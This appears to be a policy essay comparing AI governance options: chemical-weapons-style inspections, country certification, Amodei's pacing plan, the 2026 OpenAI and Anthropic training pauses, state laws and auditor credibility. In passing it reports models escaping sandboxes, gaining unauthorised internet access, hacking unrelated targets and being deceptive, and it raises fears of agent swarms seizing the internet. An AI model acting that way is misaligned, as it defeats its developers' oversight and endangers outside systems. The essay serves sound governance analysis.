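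The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets foreign inspectors into private property but leaves the government some control. If a company refuses entry, officials can ask a court for a warrant. The President may refuse an inspection that would threaten national security, and inspectors may not take samples out of the country. These restrictions made it easier for the Senate to accept the convention, but they also give other states reason to wonder what inspectors are not being shown. A similar law for AI would let a president keep inspectors out of the most important data centre.

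American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. They had helped negotiators test inspections, and they knew that members would stop trading certain chemicals with countries outside the convention, so they would lose sales if the United States stayed out. They had little business to give up under the convention, because hardly any of them made money from nerve gas. A limit on frontier training would restrict what AI companies most want to sell, so their support would be harder to win.

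The Chemical Weapons Convention's main difficulty has been with governments rather than private industry. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had gone on using chemical weapons. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none did so in the first 25 years. Routine visits to companies have been much more acceptable than accusations against governments, and with AI the feared violator could be a company or a government.

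### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system in which international inspectors would have less contact with companies. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and certify that each country's laws and regulators meet them. National regulators would license and inspect the laboratories. The proposal is modelled on civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines and aircraft makers instead of inspecting every aeroplane itself.

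The design is meant to ease the conflict between openness and security. American officials would inspect American laboratories and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones, so no company would have to show its methods to a rival government. Poorer countries without trained staff could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Trager and colleagues also suggest keeping a register of specialised chips and starting with a small group of states if a wider agreement takes too long.

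The penalty would be restrictions on trade. If a country let a company carry out frontier training runs without the required safety review, and the organisation withdrew the country's certificate, other members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from that country and stop selling it advanced chips. The company would lose customers and equipment. Car makers and software firms in the same country would also lose export markets, which would give them a reason to press their government to regain the certificate.

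Sanctions often fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with an offender would risk losing its own certificate. Members would write the trade bans into domestic law in advance and would have to act together to avoid applying them. This requires no world government, because each state controls its own ports.

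The method should work well against a country of moderate size that needs foreign chips and customers, but its effect on the United States or China is doubtful. Few governments could do without American goods, and losing a certificate would not deter a state that expected a decisive lead from its next model. The import ban is also harder to apply now than when Trager and colleagues proposed it in 2023. So many companies use AI to write software and design products that a customs officer could hardly tell which goods contain an uncertified model's work. Chip exports are easier to control because few companies make chips.

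Aviation also shows what can happen when countries rely on the manufacturer's home regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of its safety review of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and other countries followed before the United States did. Because these countries controlled their own airspace, they could protect themselves when the American regulator failed. Governments have no such protection against a foreign training run, because a dangerous model that escaped from a laboratory abroad would not have to pass through an airport or a port, and a ban on imports would come too late.

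Other countries would therefore need some way to check the home regulator, such as sending observers on its inspections or comparing its reports with the register of chips. Certification could then deal with companies that hide training runs from an honest government. It would do much less about a government that hides them itself, so countries would still need the methods for verification between rivals.

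Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of the system because they expect arms control to be slower and more difficult. Their definition of civilian AI excludes whatever is built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes. A government could therefore remove its leading laboratory from certification by nationalising it and putting it to work for the army. The other members would then have no access to the laboratory through inspections and no licence to withdraw.

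## How companies have acted under competition and domestic law

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped a training run in 2026, although no American law required it. This is evidence against the claim that competitors can never restrain themselves without an enforcer. It is also evidence against the claim that domestic authority is enough, because the US government could have limited the race between the two companies at any time that year and did not. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the companies stopped and why.

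### Amodei's three steps

Some of the pressure for a slowdown came from inside the companies. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the July statement that the subscribers later cited in their antitrust suit was an open letter from 1,224 employees. The signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown to be ready but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

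In September, Amodei (2026) went further and proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe, and outsiders time to confirm that they were, without halting training.

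The plan starts with embedded evaluators. Each company would give a team of outsiders ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it followed its own safety practices and to report incidents. They would examine the training process as well as finished models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would have desks, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this step whatever its rivals did. Next, frontier companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help because of antitrust law. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei does not insist on this order, but it makes sense for the evaluators to come first, because a company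 has little reason to believe a rival's promise to slow down until somebody can check it.

Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at an OpenAI staff meeting, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). He welcomed the plan and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk also endorsed it, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, Outlook India reports. Withholding a model would prevent some misuse but would not address the danger that worries Amodei most. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and its rivals would learn nothing about how far that work had gone.

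In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set the pace at all. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but observes that every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf replies that supervisors can do their job only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited by the company lacks that backing and may hope to work there one day for several times the salary. Karpf compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse.

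Karpf is right that a company should not decide how much risk other people bear. This objection is weaker against the use of evaluators, since Amodei also asks governments to require them, and an evaluator who cannot fine a company can still publish findings that embarrass it. But until a law requires evaluators, the company can withdraw its invitation to them.

### China as a limit and as a reason to negotiate

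Amodei argues that the danger of a Chinese lead limits how far American companies should slow down. Kumari (2026) explains in *AI slow down* that they could slow down only by as much as their present lead, because a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects move ahead. This limit is also an argument for coordination, because if American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead, they cannot safely give up more time than that on their own. A longer slowdown requires Beijing's agreement.

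Amodei accepts most of the argument from anarchy but reaches a milder conclusion, because a company with a lead can show some restraint even if no one else does. For further restraint, he wants either strong verification or terms so limited that a cheater would gain no decisive military advantage. The two governments could begin by banning AI assistance for biological weapons and testing powerful models before release. Later they might agree to limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei considers a broad limit on AI development much harder to achieve.

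Amodei also supports tighter controls on chips, arguing that a wider lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate. That timeline is hard to reconcile with the warning about dangerous swarms within a year. Amodei could answer that pacing would also postpone the danger, but only by as much as today's lead allows. The essay's language may also make cooperation harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian and a grave danger. Falcucci also cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat.

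In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) starts from the same American lead and concludes that a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In Lifland's view, it should resume only if the talks fail and Beijing seems determined to race regardless, and then proceed as slowly as it can without losing.

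Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. So he and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. In Gan's model, a leader can pause for a year, which would cover the low end of Amodei's estimate but fall far short of Lifland's.

### What the companies held back

OpenAI was the first to announce a pause. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused some of its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* adds that reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment stopped for two weeks, and that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic then disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased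 models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that this followed two incidents, and that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of them.

On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI used a flaw in the network's configuration to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, a pause of 11 days according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During the pause it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did worse on alignment tests, which measure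 how well a model follows people's intentions. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The companies made all these decisions after finding problems in their own systems. A company with no competitors would also have reason to stop a run if the model had broken out, so the pauses are limited evidence of restraint under competition. They do show that competition did not force either company to continue despite the problems.

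Anthropic's next delay is a better test because no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China.

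As part of the delay, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capability teams, such as pretraining and reinforcement learning, to safety projects (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company is training sensitive models on isolated clusters and has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

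But smaller-scale research has continued, so the delay may gain very little time. A company that postpones a large run can keep improving its methods with the models it already has, then use the better methods when the run begins. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic might therefore delay the sale of its next model by six weeks, at considerable cost to itself, and delay the danger by only days. The employees it moved could do more good than the delay if they find ways to make the model safer.

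Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping to this throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because researchers would continue using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other. If they are roughly right, a 60-day wait would gain about four months, less than the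 one or two years Amodei hoped for.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that the date moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, and a false statement there could bring legal penalties. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, but this is poor evidence about the cost of the delay because index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

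### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and nine months later it delayed its training run. OpenAI's safety framework had been conditional since 2025. It allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Although both companies are subject to a government, their policies resemble the conditional offer in Hobbes's second law of nature and are written as if that government would not act.

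On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cite the February decision. The signatories, who numbered over 1,000 within a week, include Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. They range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably agree much more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what it should do instead.

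Anthropic's position is consistent if its rivals would do worse. A comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrates the reasoning with rough numbers. If there is an 80% chance that things go well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when a rival does, then stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. But every laboratory can make this calculation in its own favour, and they cannot all be the safest. The calculation also leaves out stopping together, which might do better than 80%.

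In OpenAI's statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI had decided to pause without knowing what standards its rivals applied, and it now wants shared ones. The pause lasted only 11 days, which was unlikely to decide the race. Without an enforcer, the leading companies have held back for weeks at a time, mostly after failures of their own, and none has yet stopped for long enough to lose its place.

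Conditions in 2026 were also fairly favourable to voluntary restraint. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier, so each had only one close competitor. Both also had reason to fear the law. The day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. California has since sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents showing a "loss of control." A company may hold back to avoid lawsuits or stricter rules. The United States and China have no court above them to fear, so restraint by companies is weaker evidence of how they would behave.

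### What American law requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start before those standards are settled.

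Three states have passed laws that bind frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the requirements in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains the Illinois audits.

| Measure | Main requirements | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Auditors may examine training, but cannot stop it |
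| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | Indirect, through disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Indirect, through disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Auditors may examine past training, but companies need no approval for a new run |

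None of these measures limits the size of a training run or requires a company to get permission before starting one. Disclosure can still affect training, since an employee may report a dangerous run and a company that has published its safety practices is easier to hold to them. But each company writes its own framework, and thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the real one. The fines are also small compared with the money a company can raise. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, and Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public.

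SB 53 may also fail to cover some of the models that matter most. As enacted in 2025, it defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach that threshold.

The companies have asked for more than this. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add regular risk reports and independent evaluators to what California and New York require. Amodei's November essay proposes risk assessments each time a company starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally, and would let the government block training as well as releases. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. PYMNTS reported that senior scientists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft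 were among 22 experts who called for auditors inside frontier companies.

Pplware's *Anthropic adia o próximo modelo de IA* reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, accuses Anthropic of lobbying that contradicts the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October would have let the government act only against imminent catastrophic harm. Under that rule, officials might be unable to stop a training run whose danger was serious but uncertain.

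Congress has not required licences for frontier training, partly because many officials fear China and partly because they value fast progress for its own sake. Even a strict American law could not bind Chinese laboratories, so the limit that Amodei describes would remain.

### Whether a rival government would believe the auditors

If American law did limit training, the Chinese government would want to know whether companies were obeying it. Domestic auditors could provide evidence. OpenAI has already signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that, depending on the task, the evaluators can see source code, training data and saved copies of models, and can talk to the engineers. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work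 against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

No Chinese inspector could expect this much access to an American laboratory. Even the American evaluators have received less than Amodei promised. thezvi finds that companies have not given employee-like access because they want to protect their intellectual property, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's published assessment.

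The evaluators check whether a company's models behave well and whether its safeguards work, while a foreign government would mainly want to know how much training took place and whether the company had declared all of it. A report that an American model reliably obeys its developers might even alarm the Chinese government. An auditor could answer that government's questions by comparing the company's records of chips and electricity with its list of training runs, but none of the evaluators at OpenAI has that task.

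Beijing would then have to decide how far to trust the answer. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that an American company has done an undeclared training run, and an auditor reports none. If the auditor depends so heavily on the company that it would overlook or conceal such a run 90% of the time, the report should lower Beijing's estimate only to 28%. If the auditor is independent and would miss only 20% of such runs, the estimate should fall to 8%. Karpf's questions about who pays the evaluators and where they hope to work next therefore also matter abroad.

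Evidence is more believable when someone would be penalized for falsifying it. Even a hostile blogger accepted from Anthropic's prospectus that the delay was real, because investors could sue if it was not. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may also reveal records the company would rather keep private. Chinese officials can read such documents, which illustrates Coe and Vaynman's point that open societies are easier to check. A law could make audits more credible by giving auditors a duty to the public and penalizing false reports.

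These safeguards work because the auditor, the investor or the state has an interest in exposing the company. They would be much weaker if the federal government wanted to hide the training run. American securities law already allows an agency head, with the president's authority, to excuse a company from some record-keeping duties for national security reasons. Domestic auditing, like the certification that Trager and colleagues propose, could expose a company that deceived the government, but not one that cheated with the government's cooperation.

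Washington would have even less reason to rely on Chinese auditors. China's latest safety framework gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to continuing access, and Chinese courts and newspapers are less able than American ones to contradict their government. If the two countries only exchanged audit reports, Beijing would learn more than Washington. To learn as much, Washington would have to ask for more direct access to Chinese data centres than it offered to American ones, and Beijing could reasonably call that unequal.
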